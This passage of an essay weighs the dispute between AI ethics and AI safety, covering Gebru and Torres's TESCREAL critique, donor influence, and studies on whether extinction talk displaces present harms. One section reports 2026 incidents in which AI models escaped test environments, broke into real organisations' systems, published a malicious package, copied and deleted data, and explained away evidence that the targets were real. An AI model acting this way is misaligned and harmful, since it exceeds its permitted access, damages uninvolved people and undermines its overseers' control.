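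This argument is convincing about AI safety, where two donors supplied most of the philanthropic money. Their influence extended to public funding, as Open Philanthropy contributed $5 million to a $20 million programme on AI safety that the US National Science Foundation set up for 2023 and 2024. The argument is less convincing about AI research in general, since Microsoft agreed in 2023 to invest $10 billion in OpenAI, about 130 times what Moskovitz's and Tallinn's organisations together gave to AI safety that year.

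AI ethics did not shrink to a small remnant either. For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found 2,874 purely on safety, 2,959 purely on ethics and 609 on both. However, two of the conferences are devoted to ethics, and the similar totals don't show how much ethics research there would have been if donors had cared about it as much as safety.

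Gebru also claimed that this money had sped up the race to build AGI. Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, who had both spoken at effective altruist conferences, helped to found OpenAI in 2015 with the stated aim of building AGI that benefits everyone. OpenAI's release of GPT-3 in 2020 set off a competition to build ever larger models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, the paper Gebru co-wrote and left Google over, warned against that competition. Gebru wrote that most of the $704 million Anthropic had raised came from Tallinn, Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried.

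The money for Anthropic is her best evidence, since donors who feared AGI were paying for another company to compete at building it. It is harder to say how much these donors sped up the race, because two of her examples of harmful products, Meta's Galactica and Stability AI's image generator, came from companies with ordinary commercial reasons to compete. Balwit's point that longtermists can only steer technology, for instance by working with the safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI, is a reasonable defence of advising an existing company. To justify founding a new one, one also has to believe that a more careful competitor will make the others more careful, and that this benefit outweighs the harm of extra competition.

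Effective altruists disagreed about how to respond. On the movement's online forum, one reader called articles like Gebru's bad-faith attacks not worth the time to rebut. Another thought she was wrong to say that investors had captured safety research, but proposed to prove it by working on the harms she cared about, including the exploitation of data workers, the energy used to train models, propaganda and the concentration of power. A third, writing separately, thought researchers such as Gebru should be natural allies and said Google had treated her unfairly.

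A chance for such an alliance came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, an existential-risk charity, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The institute had received a cryptocurrency donation worth $665 million in 2021. Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who had written the "Stochastic Parrots" paper together, responded on 31 March. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as labelling synthetic media, but objected that it focused on imaginary "powerful digital minds" and overlooked the exploitation of workers, mass data theft and concentration of power that already existed. They wanted laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and take responsibility for what their products do.

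Roytburg and Miller cite support for the pause as common ground between the two fields, which is hard to reconcile with this reply. Both groups wanted companies to slow down or accept limits, but they disagreed about why. Gebru's side thought that talk of superhuman machines would do harm by making the products look more powerful than they are and the companies less responsible for them.

### Whether extinction distracts from present harm

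The editors of *Nature* made the same complaint in June 2023, when they urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday while AI was causing harm today. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, argued that if a possible catastrophe is big enough, even a low probability deserves serious attention. That argument is about what people ought to consider, and it leaves open the empirical question of whether considering such a catastrophe makes them care less about bias or lost jobs.

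*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments, with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, on whether warnings of existential risk draw concern away from AI's present harms. Participants read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity, another about its present harms and a third about its benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ only in subject.

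In the first study, reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, and their ratings for present harms by 0.18 points. In the second, as the critics feared, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms lower, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, but the difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (*p* = 0.051). The third and largest study didn't reproduce this result. It found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, too small to distinguish from zero. Participants thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

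These experiments are good evidence against the idea that frightening headlines make the public stop caring about ordinary harms, though five headlines are a weak substitute for years of coverage. They don't test the more plausible worry that concern about catastrophic risks draws money and legislative time away from those harms. A minister with one bill to draft, or a foundation with one grant to give, has to choose between two problems even if they would rate both as equally serious on a questionnaire.

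Warning about extinction may not even be a good way to get attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises more when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners worried about extinction therefore have a practical reason to take up the harms that AI ethics researchers study.

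*Caring about the future doesn't mean ignoring the present* (2022) reports that effective altruists gave more to global health in the year when longtermism became prominent than in any year before. Funding for global health therefore didn't fall as longtermism rose, though health charities might have received even more without it. The comparison is also little help in judging whether longtermism diverted money from AI ethics, which never received much from effective altruists.

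Safety and ethics researchers mostly write papers with others in their own field. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 percent of co-authorship ties joined two safety researchers or two ethics researchers, whereas random mixing between groups of similar size would give about half. The separation is less complete than that figure suggests, because about a quarter of the ties involving a safety researcher crossed to the other field, and half of the authors with at least two papers had used terms from both. A co-authorship network also can't show whether donors, training or mutual dislike keeps people apart.

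### The incidents of 2026

When Gebru wrote in 2022 of a "hypothetical AGI apocalypse", she could contrast it with harms that had already happened. Some of what safety researchers feared has since happened too, on a small scale. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Nine days later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

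In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gave a fuller account and added a fourth incident. In each incident, Anthropic had given a model a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.

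Mythos 5 kept writing in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite strong evidence that it wasn't. When investigators reran parts of the episode with clearer signs that the systems were real, it mostly carried on and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic called this biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no attempt to hide evidence, no coordination between models and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

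In these incidents, a model pursued its task through other people's computers and explained away the signs that it was doing damage. AI safety researchers set out to study this kind of failure, and now that it has had real victims, it no longer makes sense to call all such research speculative. However, the incidents are not evidence of power-seeking AI, and they leave the probability of extinction as uncertain as before.

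The same events also support Gebru's argument. A company was testing dangerous abilities in a competitive industry, a badly configured test exposed outsiders who had never agreed to take part, and the public learned of it from the company itself. Anthropic has since given METR, an outside evaluation group, wide access to investigate. METR grew out of a project supported in 2023 by the fund of Tallinn, who was also an early investor in Anthropic. These ties are no reason to think METR will be lenient, but they show that the same few donors back both the companies and the people who check them.

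## TESCREAL: the claim that seven movements form one ideology

Gebru's argument about donors didn't explain why anyone had set out to build AGI. She and Torres argued in a joint paper that a group of related ideologies was a central reason. While writing it they kept having to repeat a list of seven long words, so Torres proposed the acronym TESCREAL, with the letters roughly in the order the movements had appeared since the late 1980s. Torres explained this in June 2023 in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, ten months before First Monday published the paper. Torres was curating a series on eugenics for Truthdig when the two coined the word, according to the introduction to the site's *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?*. The investor Marc Andreessen called himself a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile for a while.

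Effective altruism and longtermism are two of the seven movements. The other five are these:

- Transhumanism aims to enhance people far beyond present limits, for instance by ending ageing or adding new senses.
- Extropianism was the first organised form of transhumanism, in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and stood for perpetual progress and self-transformation.
- Singularitarianism is the expectation that technology will one day advance faster than people can follow, perhaps because AI has begun to improve itself, and that this "Singularity" will help to bring about a radically better world.
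- Cosmism, in the modern version of the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, is the belief that humans will merge with machines, upload their minds and go far beyond present science.
- Rationalism is a community that grew out of LessWrong, a website that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, and that tries to improve how people reason and decide.

### Why Torres and Gebru group them together

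Torres compares the movements to suburbs that have sprawled into one another, leaving no clear borders. In an interview for The Nerd Reich's *Silicon Valley's Scary New Religion*, Torres calls transhumanism the backbone of the bundle, saying that some of the other movements are versions of it and the rest came out of circles the Extropians started.

The overlap in people is easy to document. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both took part in the early Extropian movement, years before Bostrom's institute or LessWrong existed. Tallinn was an early investor in DeepMind and co-founded both the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute. These ties are good evidence of influence, but people who share a mailing list or a donor can still disagree about nearly everything.

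Torres and Gebru also find a common vision, in which technology brings abundance, ends death and lets "posthuman" descendants fill the universe. In this vision, AGI is the most direct way to reach that future, but it kills everyone if it goes wrong. The vision therefore includes both a paradise and an apocalypse, as many religions do. This lets Torres and Gebru put both sides of the AI debate in one bundle. Effective accelerationists want AI developed as fast as possible and effective altruists often want it slowed, but Torres, quoted in DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, thinks "their respective visions of the future are more or less identical."

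Their evidence about attitudes to intelligence is more uneven. In Truthdig, Torres cites a Vox report that leaders of effective altruism had tested a ranking of members that deducted points for an IQ below 120. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of the paper, adds that the paper quotes prejudiced statements by key figures and points to support for Charles Murray, whose writing on race and IQ many scholars regard as racist pseudoscience. Such a ranking is ugly, but it is evidence about the people who tested it, and most members of the seven movements had no part in it.

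### The descent from eugenics

The paper traces all this to the Anglo-American eugenics of the twentieth century, which came in two waves. The first began with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century and declined in the 1970s. Its followers wanted to improve the "human stock" over many generations by encouraging people with supposedly desirable traits to have children and preventing the "unfit" from having any. The second began in the 1990s, when genetic engineering made it conceivable to change people within a single generation. Its defenders usually leave the choice to parents, which is why philosophers call it liberal eugenics. The defenders deny any connection with the earlier prejudices, but Torres and Gebru doubt this and regard the TESCREAL bundle as the second wave's prime example.

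The link between the waves is Julian Huxley, a biologist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Globaia's guide to the paper dates the word "transhumanism" to 1957, the year of Huxley's essay of that name, and the organised movement to the late 1980s. Huxley wrote the essay before his presidency, but he had been active in the society since the 1930s. In the essay he also called for a policy on population growth, because he thought the quality of people matters more than their number. The thirty-year gap between the essay and the Extropians is a bigger problem for the link. The Extropians were mostly interested in computers, freezing the dead and libertarian politics, and a shared word doesn't show that they took their programme from Huxley.

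Torres's evidence from Bostrom is more recent. In a 2002 paper, Bostrom listed among the existential risks a worry that first-wave eugenicists would have recognised. He noted that in some places people of high intellectual achievement seemed to have fewer children, and wrote that if this went on long enough, humanity might evolve into a "less brainy but more fertile species". Truthdig's quotation stops there, but Bostrom went on to discount the risk. He said that IQ scores had in fact been rising, and that natural selection works too slowly to matter before other technologies overtake it.

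Bostrom's 1996 email to the Extropian mailing list is harder to excuse. In it he wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people, said he believed this, and used a racial slur to illustrate how others would hear it. Torres found the email, and Bostrom published an apology in January 2023. Torres says Bostrom apologised for the slur without withdrawing the claim. Bostrom did repudiate the whole email and wrote that it did not represent his views, then or now. But he declined to say whether genes contribute to differences in ability between groups, leaving that to experts. That was an evasive answer to the question of whether he still believed what he had written. According to Bostrom, Oxford investigated and concluded that he was not a racist and that the apology was sincere.

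Even if the whole genealogy were correct, it wouldn't follow that transhumanism, let alone longtermism, is wrong. Galton also introduced correlation and regression, partly to study heredity, and nobody refuses to use regression for that reason. *Exploring the anti-TESCREAL ideology*, a post on the effective altruists' forum, makes a similar point by applying the same method to the critics. It traces their talk of secular millenarianism to theological and political debates of the early and middle twentieth century, so if a view's origins were enough to refute it, the critics' view would be refuted too.

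A view's origins matter when it still depends on the old premise, as some transhumanism clearly does. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom considers selecting embryos for intelligence and estimates that choosing the best of ten would add about eleven IQ points. That is second-wave eugenics by the paper's definition, and people can object to it directly, for example because of what it would mean for disabled people. Longtermism's definition, however, contains nothing about improving human stock, and total utilitarians give the same weight to a person's happiness whatever their IQ. The danger is that they may rank people by their usefulness to the future, as Beckstead did in his passage on rich and poor countries.

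*Digital Eugenics and the Extinction of Humanity* (Torres, 2025) extends the argument from selecting among humans to replacing them. It starts from an interview in which the columnist Ross Douthat asked Peter Thiel whether he would prefer the human race to endure. Thiel hesitated, eventually said yes, and then said he wanted people to be able to change their heart, mind and "whole body". The comparison with older eugenicists, who wanted to favour certain groups within the species, shows how radical it is to want to replace the species. But it also stretches the word "eugenics", because someone who wants everybody to become an immortal machine, strange as that ambition is, has not ranked the people now alive.

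### The argument about testing

The paper also makes an argument about safety testing that doesn't depend on this history. An engineer can test a bridge against the load it must carry, or a program that reads X-rays against scans that doctors have already diagnosed. In the abstract, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprinted, Gebru and Torres say that systems with specific applications allow such tests, but that an undefined system like AGI "cannot be appropriately tested for safety". OpenAI's charter, which Globaia's *A field guide to the ideologies behind the AGI race* quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition doesn't list the tasks, users or conditions to test, so a tester can't tell when the testing is finished.

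Jaiswal also reports that developers of very large models are less likely to document, or even understand, their training data. The paper recommends building "well-defined, well-scoped systems" instead.

Companies can reply that they do test general models for particular dangers, such as help with hacking. But these tests catch only the failures that testers thought to look for, and in the incidents of 2026 the tests themselves caused the damage. A regulator could avoid part of the problem by approving a general model for one use at a time, as a medicines agency does with drugs. The argument therefore supports strict limits on deployment more clearly than a ban on ever building such a system. It is still the best argument in the paper. Yudkowsky, whom Torres counts among the leading TESCREALists, reaches much the same practical conclusion for a different reason. He thinks nobody knows how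 to build AGI without killing everyone.

### Who counts as a TESCREAList

R. U. Sirius, a writer long associated with transhumanism, interviewed Torres for the magazine Mindplex and asked whether many people accept the whole bundle of ideologies. The answer depends on the definition of a TESCREAList, and Torres gives two in the Truthdig article. The first is someone who endorses "most or all" of the bundle, and the second, later in the article, is anyone "linked to more than one of these ideologies".

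| Person | Endorses "most or all" | "Linked to more than one" |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky, who wants AI development stopped | Yes | Yes |
| Andreessen, who wants it accelerated | Doubtful | Yes |
| A longtermist effective altruist who rejects transhumanism | No | Yes |
| A donor who funds only malaria nets | No | Probably not |

Yudkowsky fits the TESCREAL label more easily than Andreessen does. He came out of the Extropian movement, founded Rationalism, expects superhuman AI and hopes that people will one day reach the stars. Andreessen expects AI to augment human intelligence and lead to interstellar flight, which makes him some kind of transhumanist and perhaps a cosmist. But his "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" of October 2023 lists "existential risk" among the ideas he regards as the enemy, so he can hardly be a longtermist of Bostrom's sort. He may have been joking when he called himself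 a "TESCREAList" in his Twitter profile.

Under the strict definition, "most" of the seven movements means at least four. Torres describes Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations of transhumanism, so a convinced transhumanist can meet that threshold with what is nearly a single belief. Someone who rejects transhumanism and its variations can belong to at most three movements: Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. The strict definition therefore comes close to meaning "transhumanist". The longtermist in the third row, who might want ordinary humans to live on Earth for another million years, is a TESCREAList only on the loose definition.

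Someone who only gives to malaria charities belongs to at most one of the seven movements. But "linked to" is vague, and a donor who gives through a foundation that also funds AI safety might be linked to longtermism without knowing it. Torres later settled this case in an FAQ by excluding effective altruists who care only about global poverty or animal welfare.

The critics need both definitions. Torres calls the bundle dangerous because of a belief in a utopia so valuable that almost any means might be justified, and only the strict definition makes it likely that a TESCREAList holds that belief. But the paper's discussion of the bundle's influence uses a much longer list of people, including Musk, Thiel, Tallinn, Altman, Moskovitz, Andreessen and others, who together, in Jaiswal's summary, have given tens of billions of dollars to the bundle. Much of Moskovitz's giving has gone to malaria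 and other global health work. It is inconsistent to count that money as evidence of the ideology's power while exempting the people who care only about bednets.

### The objections

Ozy Brennan's *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, written for the magazine Asterisk, begins by conceding that the acronym is useful to outsiders to the extent that it captures beliefs shared by people who otherwise disagree. Yudkowsky and Andreessen disagree about whether AI will save or kill people, but both think that human minds aren't unique, that AI will help determine the future and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan suggests that a medieval peasant would likewise see at once how much Republicans and Democrats have in common, even though the two parties notice only their disagreements.

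Brennan objects that Torres attributes the premises of a conversation to everyone who takes part in it. An effective altruist can accept the arguments about dangerous AI and want nothing to do with posthumans. Torres's answer about global poverty meets only part of this objection, because it exempts people who ignore AI altogether but not those who worry about AI and aren't transhumanists. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, joked that he had never met a cosmist, although he was apparently great friends with them.

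Torres had also criticised the movements for their thought experiments, such as the one in which Yudkowsky concludes that it would be better to torture one person for fifty years than to let an unimaginably large number of people get a speck of dust in the eye. Brennan replies that moral philosophy is full of such cases and that most ethicists forget them when they leave the classroom. Rationalists and effective altruists are unusual in acting on some of their conclusions, which Brennan admits is the source of the danger. They talk about "getting off the crazy train", or abandoning an argument before it leads them to something monstrous, but none of them can give a principle for where to stop. Brennan describes this problem, known as fanaticism, honestly, but the reply is rather less reassuring than intended.

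The sharpest disagreement is over nuclear war. In 2023 Yudkowsky argued for an international agreement to stop the training of advanced AI, with military strikes on rogue data centres if necessary, even at some risk of a nuclear exchange. Brennan compares this with the calculations governments have made since 1945, and points out that Torres also supports a moratorium on AI, which would need enforcement too. The comparison is fair for the treaty. But when someone asked Yudkowsky how many people could be allowed to die to prevent AGI, he answered that enough had to survive to reproduce, since there would then still be "a chance of reaching the stars someday". An ordinary defence minister does not reason like that, and the answer gives Torres an example of someone whose hope for a future in space does seem to affect how he weighs deaths.

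Brennan thinks most of the remaining dispute is factual, because whether people worry more about AI than about the climate depends on whether they think AI could end humanity within thirty years, not on their philosophy. Brennan also attacks Torres's earlier call to slow or halt technological innovation, noting that for most of history only half of all children lived to fifteen. That is a good objection to halting innovation, but it is irrelevant to whether the seven movements belong together, and the essay mostly does not address the eugenics argument.

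In "Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL" (2023), James Hughes and Eli Sennesh say that the acronym presents a varied set of ideas, some of them incompatible, as the creed of a single cabal. Hughes directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies and has long advocated a democratic, left-wing transhumanism. He and Sennesh agree with some of the criticism of Silicon Valley's rich, but they argue that each of the philosophies has a progressive wing and that condemning them all makes it harder for the left to think about the future.

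"Conspiracy theory" is too strong a label, because Bostrom and Yudkowsky moved publicly from one of these movements to the next, and Torres and Gebru's argument doesn't rely on secret meetings. Hughes, who is quite possibly a TESCREAList on the loose definition, is a good counterexample to the stronger claim that transhumanism leads to reactionary politics.

### The term in 2025 and 2026

Most writers who use the word "TESCREAL" were already critical of the technology industry. Tribune's *The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite* (2025) relies on Torres to explain what the industry's leaders believe. *Whose Safety?* (November 2026) uses the TESCREAL paper's account of AI safety's roots to ask whom the field means to protect. Drawing on the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, it argues that when people in the bundle promise to liberate humanity, their idea of the human leaves out Black and other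 marginalised people. This is a better use of the eugenics argument than tracing the movements' ancestry, because one can check whose injuries an AI laboratory measures.

Adam Becker, a science journalist who trained as an astrophysicist, covered much of the same ground in *More Everything Forever* (2025). He mainly objects that the visions are implausible. He sees no good evidence that people will live in space colonies or upload their minds, and he argues that the fear of a rogue AI distracts from climate change. Most of this doesn't depend on the acronym, because the intellectual history of the people proposing a city on Mars doesn't affect how hard it would be to build. Becker is more convincing about Mars than about AI. Grouping the two invites readers to dismiss the risks of AI along with the plans for Mars, even though the break-ins of 2026 really happened.

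Wallens (2026), in *Red Lines*, applies the term TESCREAL to warnings of extinction from "Tech Bros", among whom she includes chief executives and former employees turned whistleblowers. She claims in her subtitle that such warnings conceal reactionary aims. A chief executive may well profit from making the product sound all-powerful, but it is much harder to see what a whistleblower gains, and using one label for both hides this difference.

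Money, rather than ideology, could also explain the race to build AGI. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) describes belief in AGI as cult-like, but she also notes that it was a major part of SpaceX's pitch to investors, who value the company at more than $2 trillion. Torres has always acknowledged that Microsoft and Google want profits. Ideology probably better explains why DeepMind and OpenAI were founded, when commercial prospects were remote, than why companies spend so much now.

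In 2026, the philosopher Seth Lazar called the TESCREAL account highly polemical and said it ignores many other strands in the history of AI. Torres replied that being polemical is in the eye of the beholder. That doesn't answer Lazar's historical point, which is strong, because computer scientists wanted to build thinking machines independently of transhumanism. John McCarthy and three colleagues proposed in 1955 to find out how to make machines simulate every feature of intelligence, two years before Huxley's essay and more than thirty years before the Extropians.

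Torres has not given up the larger claim. Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, still writes of a single "TESCREAL movement" and pleads with journalists to stop giving a platform to its members, who include Bostrom and Nate Soares. Soares has campaigned with Yudkowsky for a worldwide ban on superhuman AI. A week later, after the American midterm elections, Torres (2026), in *The Overton Window Shifts Toward TESCREAL*, announced plans for an anti-TESCREAL institute that would try to influence newly elected progressives in Congress. If it opens, its staff and Soares will both be asking those politicians to restrain the AI companies.
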